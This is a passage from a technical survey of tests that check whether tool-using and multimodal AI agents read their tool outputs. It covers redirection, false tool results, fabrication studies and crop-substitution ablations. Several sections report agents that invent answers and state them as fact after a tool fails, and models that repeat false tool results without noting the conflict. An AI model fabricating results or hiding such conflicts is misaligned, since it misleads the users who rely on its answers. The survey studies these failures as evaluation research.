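n is the number of times the agent makes a call that no longer works. The agent can't know about the problem until it has tried once, so a run with only one failed call scores e⁰ = 1. Two failed calls give a score of e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37, and four give e⁻³ ≈ 0.05. An agent with these three runs would average 0.47.

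| Observation | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error message | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Redirection to another tool | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| Redirection to another value | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

The untrained model answered few questions correctly but was good at following redirections. SFT removed most of this ability within the first 200 training steps.

Under the formula, an agent that calls the broken tool once and then makes up the answer should earn a perfect score, because n = 1. The reported figures only make sense if such runs score zero. With the distance tool, the SFT model's AES after a redirection to another tool was 0.12. By the formula alone, a score that low would require an average of at least two extra calls per affected run, yet the model's calls per question rose only from 2.88 to 2.90. Its low score must therefore come mainly from runs where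 it continued without the missing result, rather than from retrying.

### New names for the returned fields

In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) changed the layout more drastically. They wrote 40 simple tools with fixed outputs and used 16 of them to test seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A route planner, for instance, returns separate fields for the origin, destination, means of transport, distance and duration. A program then renames the fields, reorders them or nests them inside other fields, and the model has to recover the original result.

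The models succeeded in 46% of these cases on average, compared with 98% of unaltered tasks. Renaming the tools themselves lowered the average only to 93%. The scrambled database test may have been easier to pass because it kept the label "location", whereas these cases may require a model to work out what an unfamiliar label means.

The 98% isn't a fair baseline. In the protocol Zheng and colleagues describe, a model passes an unaltered task by making the right call, but with altered output it must also interpret the result and report it. Some of the 52-point gap may come from this extra step. To measure the effect of the layout alone, a tester would need to have the models report unaltered results too. The low scores also aren't evidence of memorised layouts, because the researchers did not fine-tune the models on these tools. Testing for memorisation would require comparing the same model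 before and after fine-tuning, as with PIPE's renamed actions.

Removing fields lowered success even further, to an average of 14%. Some of these tasks may have been impossible, because a human annotator could recover at least part of the answer from the remaining text in only 41 of 60 cases, including just seven of the 20 most severe. When the output instead contained wrong values or competing answers, the models succeeded about 61% of the time.

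### Failed calls and invented answers

An agent that gets only part of a result may fill in the rest. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents multi-step tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and made the tools fail in nine ways. Across 2,100 runs, the agents ended with a wrong answer stated as fact 6% to 26% of the time. The kind of failure affected the results more than the choice of model. Partial data led to invented answers in up to 38% of runs, while a denial of access usually led the agent to admit failure. This difference suggests that the agents read what the tools returned but didn't always notice what was missing.

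A tester has to rule out memory as the source of an answer to be sure that the agent invented it. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) does this with 1,024 questions about fictional bank accounts, patients, flights and the like. If the tool returns no balance for account ACCT-88213-K and the agent states one anyway, the agent must have made it up.

Error messages alone can be a weak test of reading. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) intercepted the first call and returned a time-out, a server error, malformed data or a notice that a parameter was no longer valid. Accuracy fell by roughly 30% across 21 models. But a model gets full credit if it retries with the correct tool, so one that automatically repeats its last call can often pass without reading the message. A message that redirects the agent to a new tool or value is a better test, because the agent can't guess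 either from habit.

### False facts against remembered ones

*MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) tests models that may doubt a tool because they already have their own answer, unlike the agent in the scrambled database, which had no reason to doubt its tools. The researchers assembled 542 factual questions, mostly about people, dates and places, and independently checked the short answer to each. Each model first answers without a tool and has to guess if it is unsure. It then sees the same question with a completed tool call, for which the researchers supply the correct answer, a plausible false one, an error message or nothing. With three wordings of the instructions, this gives 6,504 test cases.

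One question was which actor played Colonel Potter in the TV series *M\*A\*S\*H*. A model correctly answered Harry Morgan on its own. When the tool returned McLean Stevenson, who played a different commanding officer, the model changed its answer to Stevenson.

Because the researchers know whether the model and the tool are each right, they can distinguish useful trust from harmful trust. These are the percentages for the four instruction-tuned models:

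| Model | Keeps its correct answer when the tool is wrong | Follows the tool when only the tool is right | Repeats the tool's answer when both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.1 | 93.1 | 78.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2 | 86.3 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.5 | 91.8 | 86.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.9 | 86.0 | 78.4 |

The models usually followed the tool's output, whether it was right or wrong. In a single test, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model behaved similarly, keeping its correct answer in only 21% of cases. Two annotators checked 120 responses to false tool results and found none that acknowledged a conflict with the model's prior knowledge.

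Varlamov and colleagues then fine-tuned the four models on a balanced set of examples, half with a correct tool result and half with a false one, and tested them on questions they had not seen. The aim was for a model to keep more of its correct answers without following correct results less often. This worked for Llama, which kept 14 points more of its correct answers, and for Gemma, which kept 17 points more and followed correct results more often. Qwen became more likely to follow the tool whether it was right or wrong. Mistral kept 42 points more of its correct answers but followed correct results 28 points less, so it had mostly learned to follow the tool less.

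A second method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains a model to prefer one given answer over another. It succeeded with the same two models, but by smaller margins. Fine-tuning can evidently improve a model's judgement about tools, but Mistral would have looked like the greatest success if the test had contained only false results.

### When following a false value is right

An agent that gives up a correct answer for a false one may still have made a reasonable decision. Suppose its memory is right with probability p and the tool is right with probability q, independently. The probability that only the tool is right is q(1 − p), and the probability that only the memory is right is p(1 − q). The first is larger whenever q is larger than p. So when the two disagree, the agent should follow the more reliable source, even though this will sometimes lead it to a false answer.

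In *MemToC*, following the tool was usually the better choice. With the main wording, Llama's unaided answer was right on 162 questions and wrong on 378, and the tool returned true and false answers equally often. In conflicts where either Llama or the tool was right, always following the tool would therefore have given the correct answer in 378 of 540 cases, or 70%.

Many of the remembered answers were probably also weak guesses. In a pilot that let models say they didn't know, Qwen declined to answer 104 of 107 questions. Replacing a lucky guess with a tool's result isn't evidence that a model accepts tool outputs uncritically.

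*SSCBench* (2026) plants false facts in simulated shop and airline records and records whether the agent sees contrary evidence before it first relies on one. An agent that acts on a false date and sees the true one only later had no reason to doubt the false one when it acted. The benchmark plants faults only in tasks that the same agent has already solved without them, so a failure can't simply mean that the task was too hard.

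### Obedience and refusal as evidence of reading

As with the invoice, an agent that switches to McLean Stevenson almost certainly used the tool's output, while one that sticks to Harry Morgan may have ignored or rejected it. A tester can find out which by varying how believable the false value is.

Yang and colleagues showed that agents reject large errors in falsified arithmetic more often than small ones. They also tested web search by giving 14 models 418 factual questions and rewriting the search results to contain one of three kinds of false answer. The examples here are for a question about the German chancellor.

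| False answer in the search results | Example | Agents gave it as their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor | 68.0% |
| Taken from an unrelated question | 11 | 12.6% |
| Invented or implausible | Teslan Fengrave | 36.9% |

An agent that ignored the search results would almost never give the last two answers, and one that copied from a fixed slot would give all three about equally often. The large differences suggest that the agents used the results and checked whether they made sense. They were better at spotting an answer of the wrong type than an unfamiliar name. But in about one run in eight they accepted the number 11 as a chancellor, which looks a lot like copying from a slot.

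Some agents may have named Scholz because their own knowledge was out of date. Yang and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions a model had answered correctly without search in at least two of three attempts. When shown plausible false results, models still gave up the right answer in 56.4% of these cases. The researchers also ran part of the search test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These models accepted the plausible false answer about half the time, and in 33% to 40% of cases where they had answered correctly without search.

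In *MemToC*, Varlamov and colleagues found similar evidence in all five models they tested. When neither the model nor the tool was right, each model was 8 to 20 percentage points less likely to repeat a false answer from the wrong period or country than a closer one. The wording of error messages also mattered. On questions that Llama could answer by itself, it gave its own correct answer 9% of the time after a message that the service was unavailable, and 35% after one that denied permission. A model that ignored the message would have responded to both in the same way.

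*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) alters the agent's call after the agent has written it, so that a request about London, for instance, becomes one about Manchester. The tool then returns a genuine result for the wrong city. If the result names the city, the agent can notice the mistake by reading carefully, without outside knowledge. If it then refuses to use the figures, that is strong evidence that it read the result carefully.

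### Whether the label matters

An agent might rely on text because it comes from a tool, regardless of its content. To test this, Varlamov and colleagues presented the same answers as a passage from a document search instead of a tool result. When neither source was right, Qwen repeated the false answer 35 points less often and Llama 11 points less often, while the other three models showed no clear change. But the influence of true answers also fell, by 25 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama. So Llama relied less on the passage whether its answer was true or false, and only Qwen became noticeably better at rejecting false answers in particular.

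Yang and colleagues found that models accepted false arithmetic far more often when it came from a code tool than when the user supplied the same output. The source made little difference for search results or for summaries written by another model, except that false search results were somewhat more persuasive as background text than as tool output.

A tester who pastes a false result into an ordinary prompt may therefore underestimate how readily an agent would follow it in a real tool call. Small changes to the instructions can also have large effects. Qwen was the best of the four instruction-tuned models at keeping its correct answers under one wording of the *MemToC* prompt and the worst under another, so a ranking of models from a single prompt is unreliable.

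### Text tools in multimodal agents

Many of a multimodal agent's tools return text, including text readers, object detectors and search engines. Redirection tests should transfer to these with little change. For example, the invoice agent's text reader could return an error stating that it now requires mode=3, a value the agent can't get from the photograph. The tester can then check whether the agent's next call uses that value, instead of relying on a final answer that the agent could have read off the photograph. This test seems worth running both before and after fine-tuning, because in the scrambled database results, SFT nearly eliminated a skill that the original model had.

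Results from false values are harder to interpret, because the agent can now get its answer from the picture, as it could from memory in *MemToC*. The tester can still use the same design by first recording the agent's answer from a run with the image but no tool, then returning a false total. But whether the agent should follow that total depends on how well it can read the photograph.

A tester could blur the printed total in stages while the tool keeps returning the same false figure. An agent that weighs the two sources should switch to the tool's figure as the print gets harder to read. One that copies whatever the tool returns would give the false figure even when the print is clear, and one that ignores the tool would never give it.

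## Tests that remove the tool, the call or the result

The simplest way to test whether a multimodal agent needs its tool is to remove the tool and count how many more questions the agent gets wrong. Researchers have run this test on many agents that work with images, so the results bear more directly on multimodal agents than the text-only results do. But the test measures how much the tool helps the agent, and an agent can read its observations carefully without answering any better. Other tests therefore remove only the call or only the result.

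### The same model with and without its tool

Wang and colleagues ran six visual agents on five benchmarks, with and without tools. Five of the agents crop and zoom through a fixed tool, while Thyme writes Python code to do it. In the runs with tools, each agent used the prompt and software its developers had released. For the runs without tools, the researchers replaced the prompt with a general instruction to reason step by step and switched off the software that executes calls. They kept the weights and sampling settings the same.

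The benchmarks test small details in large or cluttered images. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each agent gained from having the tool.

| Agent | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | VisualProbe | MME-RealWorld-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.0 | −1.4 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Pixel Reasoner | +3.6 | −0.4 | +4.2 | +7.6 | +10.0 |
| Mini-o3 | +5.5 | +4.8 | +5.8 | +21.3 | +11.9 |
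| Qwen3-VL-8B | +6.9 | +5.0 | +3.8 | +11.7 | −3.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | +4.4 | 0.0 | −1.6 | +6.8 | −1.3 |
| Thyme | +3.0 | +3.6 | +4.8 | +2.6 | +6.3 |

DeepEyes makes about one call per question on V* and scores 83.3% with or without the tool. At the other extreme, the tool raises Mini-o3 from 33.7% to 55.0% on VisualProbe, a benchmark that Mini-o3's developers built. The agent did worse with its tool in seven of the 30 comparisons.

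The smaller differences mean little. V* has only 191 questions, so one question is worth about half a point. Mini-o3 also samples its answers at random. Over four runs with the tool, it averaged 85.1% on V*, compared with 87.8% in the run used for the table. Using the average would reduce its gain on V* from 5.5 points to 2.8.

Even a reliable difference is hard to interpret. A gain of zero can hide equal numbers of corrected answers and new mistakes. A large gain doesn't prove that the returned images caused it, because the agent also had a different prompt and more steps in which to reason. (On V*, Wang and colleagues trace most of the gain to a minority of runs, using a test that replaces single images.)

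### The tool-free run depends on the prompt

A tool's measured benefit can depend on how the prompt tells the model that it has no tool. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) also tested Thyme with and without its tool, but their tool-free prompt forbade code and asked for reasoning in text only. On V* and the two HR-Bench sets, Thyme's scores with the tool differ by at most 1.3 points between the two studies, while its tool-free scores differ by about four. The tool therefore appears to add 3.0, 3.6 and 4.8 points in one study and −1.1, −1.5 and 0.2 in the other. The studies also check answers slightly differently, but the prompt is the more likely cause of the discrepancy.

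*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that describing a tool in the prompt while forbidding its use can lower a model's score. On V*, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 90.1% with a crop-and-zoom tool, 82.7% when the prompt didn't mention the tool, and 57.1% when the prompt described it but the model wasn't allowed to use it. Using the last figure as the baseline would make the tool's benefit look like 33.0 points instead of 7.4. Across six benchmarks, Qwen3-VL-8B scored an average of 13.0 points lower with the forbidden tool than with a prompt that left it out. The drop was 5.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no earlier training with this tool.

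An agent that has learned to expect a tool may do worse without one simply because the situation is unfamiliar, so a drop in the tool-free score is weak evidence that the agent needed the tool's output. If the score doesn't drop despite the unfamiliar prompt, that is stronger evidence that the agent didn't need the output.

Researchers can avoid the problem by training a comparison model that never has a tool. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) describes a visual agent that used tools in about 20% of its early training runs and later stopped using them. An otherwise identical agent that had no tools in training or testing reached 58.1% accuracy, 1.1% lower than the first agent. The paper attributes the gap to the early calls helping the first agent explore, but a gap this small between two training runs could be chance.

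### Problems that only the tool solves

Two runs with the same score may solve different problems, and the tool may be responsible for some of the solutions. Guo and colleagues therefore compared results problem by problem across 15 benchmarks covering photographs, printed text, charts and mathematics. They studied DeepEyesV2 and Thyme in five settings.

| Setting | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
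| Tool-enabled | Ran the released agent with its tools |
| Tool-free | Ran the same agent with a prompt that forbids code |
| Pure-text reasoner | Trained a separate model without any tool calls |
| Format only | Kept the agent's calls and replaced each result with an empty placeholder |
| Result only | Kept the results and deleted the calls |

The researchers built the pure-text reasoner by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on part of DeepEyesV2's training data, after a larger model had rewritten the demonstrations to replace tool calls with text reasoning. They then trained it further with outcome-only RL.

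DeepEyesV2 did better with its tools on some benchmarks and worse on others. On TreeBench, which tests detailed visual reasoning, it scored 41.5% with tools and 33.1% without. On WeMath, a set of mathematics problems, it scored 37.8% with tools and 43.1% without.

Guo and colleagues took all the problems that an agent solved with tools and counted how many the tool-free run or the pure-text reasoner also solved. The overlap was 93.2% for DeepEyesV2 and 96.0% for Thyme, but it was lower on some benchmarks. For DeepEyesV2, 18.5% of the TreeBench problems that the agent solved with tools were solved by neither alternative, and the figure was 25.7% for MathVision, another mathematics set.

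These figures favour the tool-free settings, because a problem counts if either one solves it. On questions with four options, at least one of two models guessing at random would be right about 44% of the time. If the comparison uses only the tool-free run, the benchmark-level figures give an overlap of about 85% for DeepEyesV2 and 91% for Thyme.

Even Thyme's remaining 9% is mostly not due to tools. Thyme called a tool on only 804 of roughly 28,000 questions. Without tools, it missed about 1,450 of the questions it had solved with tools available, but it had called a tool on only about 36 of them. The other 1,400 or so show how many answers can change when a tester rewords the prompt and reruns the model, even if the overall score barely moves. DeepEyesV2 called a tool on nearly every question, so we can't separate the two effects this way, but some of its remaining 15% presumably also comes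 from rewording and rerunning.

On questions where DeepEyesV2 called a tool, the calls also corrected about as many answers (9.3%) as they made wrong (9.4%), compared with its tool-free answers. On TreeBench, however, they corrected 19.3% and made 10.9% wrong, so the tools seem to help with some kinds of question.

### Unnecessary does not mean unread

A high overlap shows that an agent could have managed without its tool. The invoice agent may actually take the total from its text reader, even though a tool-free run could get it from the photograph. Guo and colleagues found signs of this in DeepEyesV2. The tool-free run solved 59.7% of the problems for which a judge model had labelled the tool's output as new, correct and properly used.

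A text-only experiment makes the distinction clearer. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, gave models a calculator and 2,500 school mathematics problems, most of them padded with distracting details. They added the parts of tool use one at a time. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Condition | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning, no tool | 85.4 |
| Tool-calling prompt format, no tool | 84.8 |
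| Calls that return an uninformative stub | 30.6 |
| Calls that return the calculator's real result | 52.1 |

Replacing the stubs with real results raised accuracy by 21 points, so the agent's answers depended heavily on what the calculator returned. Of the 673 problems it solved with real results but not with stubs, it also solved 603 (89.6%) by ordinary reasoning without a tool. The agent was therefore using a calculator it mostly didn't need, though a tester who looked only at this overlap might conclude that it ignored the calculator. Overall, the agent scored 33 points higher without the calculator.

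The same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1-mini, whose accuracy was 48.8% with stubs and 76.6% with real results. It used ordinary reasoning to solve 95.4% of the problems that had benefited from real results.

### Deleting the result or the call

The format-only and result-only settings come closer to testing whether an agent reads tool outputs. Guo and colleagues took the agent's existing runs, deleted one part of each, and had the model write a new final answer. They then measured agreement as the percentage of questions on which the new and original answers were both right or both wrong. The tool-free run serves as a reference.

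| Agent | Task | Tool-free | Result only | Format only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyesV2 | Real-world images | 82.9 | 82.8 | 90.0 |
| DeepEyesV2 | Printed text | 90.7 | 92.8 | 93.9 |
| DeepEyesV2 | Charts | 83.3 | 85.8 | 90.8 |
| DeepEyesV2 | Mathematics and logic | 76.8 | 77.7 | 82.9 |
| Thyme | Real-world images | 92.4 | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| Thyme | Printed text | 95.9 | 99.0 | 96.5 |
| Thyme | Charts | 93.0 | 96.3 | 95.9 |
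| Thyme | Mathematics and logic | 84.8 | 89.6 | 88.8 |

DeepEyesV2 stays closer to its normal behaviour when it keeps its tool calls but loses the results than when it keeps the results but loses the calls. On real-world images, keeping only the results brought it no closer to normal than removing the tools altogether. Its scores follow the same pattern. On ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, it scored 88.1% normally, 87.1% with only the calls, and 80.2% with only the results.

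One reason may be that some calls return nothing useful. Guo and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to identify what a glove in a photograph was made of. It wrote code that displayed the original photograph again, so deleting the result would have removed no information.

The call can also contain much of what the agent needs. Code that multiplies two numbers from a diagram records which numbers matter, and a capable model can often multiply them without the tool. In the result-only setting, some of the drop in performance may occur because every result in training followed a call, so a result on its own is unfamiliar to the model.

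DeepEyesV2's performance still depends on tool results in some tasks. Deleting the results lowered its score on MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, from 52.2% to 48.0%. Scores varied by at most 1.3 points between repeated runs, so this 4.2-point drop is probably real.

Thyme used its tool so rarely that most of its figures compare runs with no call or result to delete. It made calls on only 16 of about 7,500 chart questions, so the edits can explain at most 0.2 percentage points of disagreement there. Most of the actual disagreement, about 4%, must come from rerunning the model or rescoring its answers. Agreement was slightly higher in the result-only setting on all four kinds of task, which suggests that the result matters slightly more than the call. But printed text was the only kind where Thyme made enough calls (410) and showed a large enough difference (2.5 percentage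 points) for the comparison to mean much.

### What a placeholder tells the model

An empty placeholder is still an observation, and a model may treat it as a sign that the tool has failed. Wang and colleagues returned a black image when Qwen3-VL-8B requested a crop of a glove. The model output an apology for a technical problem with the image and worked out the answer from the original photograph. The final answer alone would not show that the model had read the black image and rejected it.

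A placeholder result can also badly hurt the performance of a model that would have done well with no tool. In the calculator experiment, Qwen3-4B lost 54 points when it went from a tool-calling format without a tool to calls that returned placeholders. It then regained 21 points with real results, but some of that gain may come as much from removing the placeholders as from the information in the results.

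Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, dealt with this by making the placeholder familiar to the model. They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 65,000 of DeepEyesV2's trajectories. One version received the returned images as usual. The other, called TextCall, received the words "[Image output skipped]" in place of every returned image, in both training and testing. TextCall scored 78.0% on V* and the ordinary version 78.5%, a difference of one question. Averaged over six benchmarks, TextCall scored 1.4 points higher.

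So training with the returned images brought no overall advantage. However, before this training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 80.6% on V* when it answered directly, and its average over the six benchmarks works out to 73.9%. After training, TextCall averaged 71.2% and the ordinary version 69.8%. Since neither kind of training improved on direct answering, this is a poor setting for testing whether returned images help. The result also comes from one base model and one training run of each kind.

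Shao and colleagues propose that the useful part of a tool call is the text the model writes before the result arrives, in which it describes what to look for and where. To test this, they took 1,000 training examples, kept only the first block of reasoning and the cropping code, and had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, answer the questions. It got 51.2% right from the question alone, 73.5% with the image, and 73.1% with the text instead of the image. But the stronger models that wrote this text had already seen the image, so they may have described what they saw. The experiment shows that the text around a call can contain the answer, which gives testers good reason to be suspicious of high format-only scores.

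A further experiment supports the idea that both the code and the reasoning in this text matter. Shao and colleagues trained three versions of TextCall on a smaller set of 9,500 examples. Over three benchmarks, the full version averaged 73.1%, the version without code 66.3%, and the version without reasoning 61.8%.

### Separating gains from harms

All of these tests examine finished agents. Ma and colleagues followed two models through RL to see how much of their improvement came from using the tool better. Their method is called MED, for Measure, Explain, Diagnose. At each checkpoint they ran the model with a crop-and-zoom tool and without one, and calculated the gap

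G = accuracy with the tool − accuracy without it.

To split this gap into parts, let F be the questions that the tool-free run gets wrong and S the ones it gets right. The accuracy with the tool is

P(F) × P(right | F) + P(S) × P(right | S),

where "right" means right with the tool available. The tool-free accuracy is simply P(S). Subtracting it, and using the fact that P(right | S) − 1 = −P(wrong | S), gives

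G = P(F) × P(right | F) − P(S) × P(wrong | S).

The gap is therefore the share of questions that having the tool fixes minus the share that it breaks. Each share can be divided again according to whether the model actually called the tool, which gives four terms:

G = P(F) × P(call | F) × P(right | call, F) (call gain)

+ P(F) × P(no call | F) × P(right | no call, F) (schema gain)

− P(S) × P(call | S) × P(wrong | call, S) (call harm)

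− P(S) × P(no call | S) × P(wrong | no call, S) (schema harm)

The schema terms cover questions where the model did not call the tool but its answer changed anyway. They are named after the tool's schema, whose presence in the prompt may distract the model or change how it reasons.

Here is an invented example with 100 questions, of which the tool-free run gets 60 right.

| Without the tool | With the tool available | Questions | Right | Wrong | Term |
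|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Calls it | 25 | 10 | 15 | Call gain: +10 |
| Wrong | Doesn't call it | 15 | 3 | 12 | Schema gain: +3 |
| Right | Calls it | 30 | 26 | 4 | Call harm: −4 |
| Right | Doesn't call it | 30 | 28 | 2 | Schema harm: −2 |

With the tool available, the model gets 10 + 3 + 26 + 28 = 67 questions right. The gap is 67 − 60 = 7 points, which matches 10 + 3 − 4 − 2. Each term is a product of three factors that help explain the gap. The call gain, for example, is 0.40 × 25/40 × 10/25 = 0.10. It could shrink because the model has fewer failures left to correct, calls the tool on fewer of them, or succeeds less often when it calls.

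Suppose that more training raises the number of questions the model gets right from 60 to 75 without the tool, and from 67 to 80 with it. The gap between the two scores narrows from seven points to five. A benchmark that measured only the score with the tool would show a 13-point gain, even though the model's dependence on the tool had fallen.

### How much of the improvement comes from the tool

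Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B with outcome-only RL on about 15,000 examples. Qwen3-VL-8B had already been trained with a crop-and-zoom tool. The table gives averages over six benchmarks, in per cent.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-VL-7B before | After | Qwen3-VL-8B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the tool | 48.4 | 63.4 | 53.0 | 69.3 |
| Accuracy with the tool | 41.9 | 65.4 | 61.2 | 74.2 |
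| Wrong tool-free answers that calls corrected | 9.7 | 13.2 | 41.1 | 36.6 |
| Right tool-free answers that calls broke | 39.8 | 4.4 | 15.7 | 6.8 |

Both models improved greatly when tested without the tool. Using the tool initially lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by about six points but later raised it by two. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the gain from the tool fell from about eight points to five.

To summarise such changes over the whole of training, Ma and colleagues measured the area under two curves, one for the change in tool-free accuracy and one for the change in the gap. The tool's share is

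area for the gap ÷ (area for tool-free accuracy + area for the gap).

The tool's share of the total change was 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL-8B, so more than 70% of the change was already present in the tool-free runs. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 0.20 to 0.41 and 0.10 to 0.31. The share is also calculated from areas that ignore the direction of change. The gap shrank for Qwen3-VL-8B, so 0.22 is not the tool's share of the improvement.

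To test whether practice with the tool had caused the rise in tool-free accuracy, Ma and colleagues repeated the training without the tool. Both models ended within one percentage point of the tool-free accuracy they had reached after training with it. *Thinking Once Is Enough* (2026) cites similar evidence from DeepEyes, where training on text reasoning without additional images also brought strong gains. It concludes that new visual evidence can't account for all of the improvement in such agents, though tools may still be necessary in some cases.

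### Less harm, but little more help

The last two rows of the table show that tool calls turned far fewer correct answers into wrong ones than before, but corrected wrong answers at about the same rate, given the uncertainty in the estimates. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models learned to limit the harm from tool calls rather than to master the tool.

This comparison is slightly biased against the trained models, because the questions they still get wrong without the tool are harder than the ones they got wrong before training. The success rate of calls rose substantially on the original set of failures, but it hardly improved on questions that the model failed without the tool both before and after training.

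Call harm can fall because the model has learned to crop the right part of the image, to reject misleading crops, or to ignore crops altogether. A model that ignored every crop would keep its tool-free answer after each call, so call harm and call gain would both approach zero. Ignoring crops doesn't explain the Qwen3-VL-8B results well, since that model's calls still corrected 37% of wrong answers after training. It is harder to rule out for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose calls corrected 13%.

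A corrected answer doesn't prove that the model read the tool output either, because answers also change for unrelated reasons, as Thyme's did. Ma and colleagues had two doctoral students and Gemini 3 Pro review all 269 call gains from the final checkpoints. The reviewers agreed that the crop had helped in 93% of Qwen3-VL-8B's cases but only 63% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

The researchers also inspected questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed without the tool, both before and after training, and still failed with it. There were 370 of these across three benchmarks. The model made no tool call on 271 of them, and in a sample of 100 of those, it should have called the tool on 82. In the 99 cases where it did call the tool, it cropped the wrong area 52 times, and 10 times it cropped the right area but the detail was still too hard to make out. In the other 37, a human inspector could see everything needed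 to answer the question in the crop, but the model still answered incorrectly.

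## Tests that replace every returned image

An empty placeholder shows the agent that its tool has failed. A tester can make the fault less obvious by returning a normal-looking picture of the wrong thing. If the invoice agent asks for an enlarged crop of the total, the tester's software might return a crop of the supplier's address. An agent that depends on its crops should notice the mistake or answer less accurately, while one that ignores them should behave as it did before.

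In the basic procedure, the software intercepts every tool call in a run and returns a substitute image, usually the same size as the one it replaces. The original input image stays in the agent's context throughout. The tester then compares the results with those of ordinary runs.

### Live runs and recorded ones

A tester can also swap the images in a finished run. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tested DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner this way. They kept the written reasoning, replaced each crop with one from another part of the picture, and checked whether the final answer changed. Accuracy on V* fell by 1.05 points for DeepEyes and 1.64 for Pixel Reasoner, and neither change was statistically significant. When Liu and colleagues kept the crops and had GPT-4o insert mistakes into the reasoning, accuracy fell by 13.09 and 8.20 points.

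The reasoning that follows a crop often describes what was in it, so the agents may seem to have ignored their crops even if they used them. If the invoice agent wrote "the total is 418.20" after seeing the real crop, it can copy that number from its own notes once the crop is gone. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the images during live runs, so that the agent never saw a real crop. However, the agent may then make different calls, and its run may differ from the ordinary one in much more than the images.

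Wang and colleagues replaced two agents' crops with random ones while the agents ran, and scores on V* changed little. DeepEyes gained 0.5 points and Pixel Reasoner lost 2.1.

### Choosing the substitute

Each substitute removes the information in the crop but keeps something else the same.

| Substitute | What stays the same | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No image | The call and the text around it | The format is unfamiliar |
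| Blank or masked image | The presence and size of an image | The fault is obvious |
| Random noise | Size, and some variation between pixels | The fault is obvious |
| Blurred or pixelated crop | The place and its coarse appearance | Enough detail may survive |
| Random crop of the same picture | The look of a genuine crop | It may contain the answer, or mislead |
| Random crop that avoids the target | The look of a genuine crop | It may mislead, and someone must mark every target |

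A random crop is the best control for the effect of receiving any plausible image, which can be large. *When Should a VLM Look?* (2026) describes a case where the real crop raised a model's score for the correct answer from 0.65 to 0.88, but random patches of the same size raised it to 0.95. Someone who compared the real crop only with no image would have wrongly attributed the improvement to the crop's content.

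But random crops can include the thing the agent is looking for. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VisualNeedle*, measured how much this matters. Their benchmark has 300 questions about crowded scenes such as streets and bookcases, and in 99% of them the target takes up no more than 1% of the picture. They tried several substitutes on two models, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Condition | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
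|---|---|---|
| Real crops | 31.2 | 56.0 |
| No tool | 14.3 | 16.3 |
| Black images | 8.3 | 12.0 |
| Blurred crops | 11.3 | 14.0 |
| Pixelated crops | 12.7 | 17.3 |
| Random crops | 23.7 | 25.7 |
| Random crops without the target | 10.3 | 13.3 |

Random crops preserved more than half of GPT-5.4's gain from the tool and about a quarter of Gemini's. The gain disappeared when the researchers kept the target out of the crops. GPT-5.4 may have kept more of its gain because it makes about 11 calls per question with real crops, compared with fewer than four for Gemini, and each call is another chance to include the target.

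Wang and colleagues' random crops could still contain the target, so their test may underestimate how much some agents need the real crops. This can't explain the result for DeepEyes, though, because noise and black images also changed its score on V* by no more than half a point.

### Changes in reasoning, calls and answers

In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced every image returned to the agents CodeV, Pixel Reasoner and DeepEyes on V*, then examined the agents' behaviour as well as their answers. CodeV crops images by writing Python code, and its training rewarded crops that showed something relevant to the question. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each agent's behaviour changed.

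| Agent | What changed | Mask | Noise | Random crop | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeV | Reasoning | 85.9 | 90.1 | 82.7 | 79.2 |
| CodeV | Later calls | 48.9 | 50.8 | 44.5 | 24.1 |
| CodeV | Answer | 9.6 | 8.0 | 8.9 | 8.4 |
| Pixel Reasoner | Reasoning | 39.7 | 28.7 | 28.3 | 16.8 |
| Pixel Reasoner | Later calls | 18.3 | 17.3 | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| Pixel Reasoner | Answer | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
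| DeepEyes | Reasoning | 5.8 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepEyes | Later calls | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| DeepEyes | Answer | 5.2 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 4.7 |

CodeV changed its answer on 8% to 10% of questions, compared with roughly 1% to 6% for the other two. It changed its answer on just four to nine more questions than DeepEyes, so judged by answers alone, it would look only slightly more dependent on its crops.

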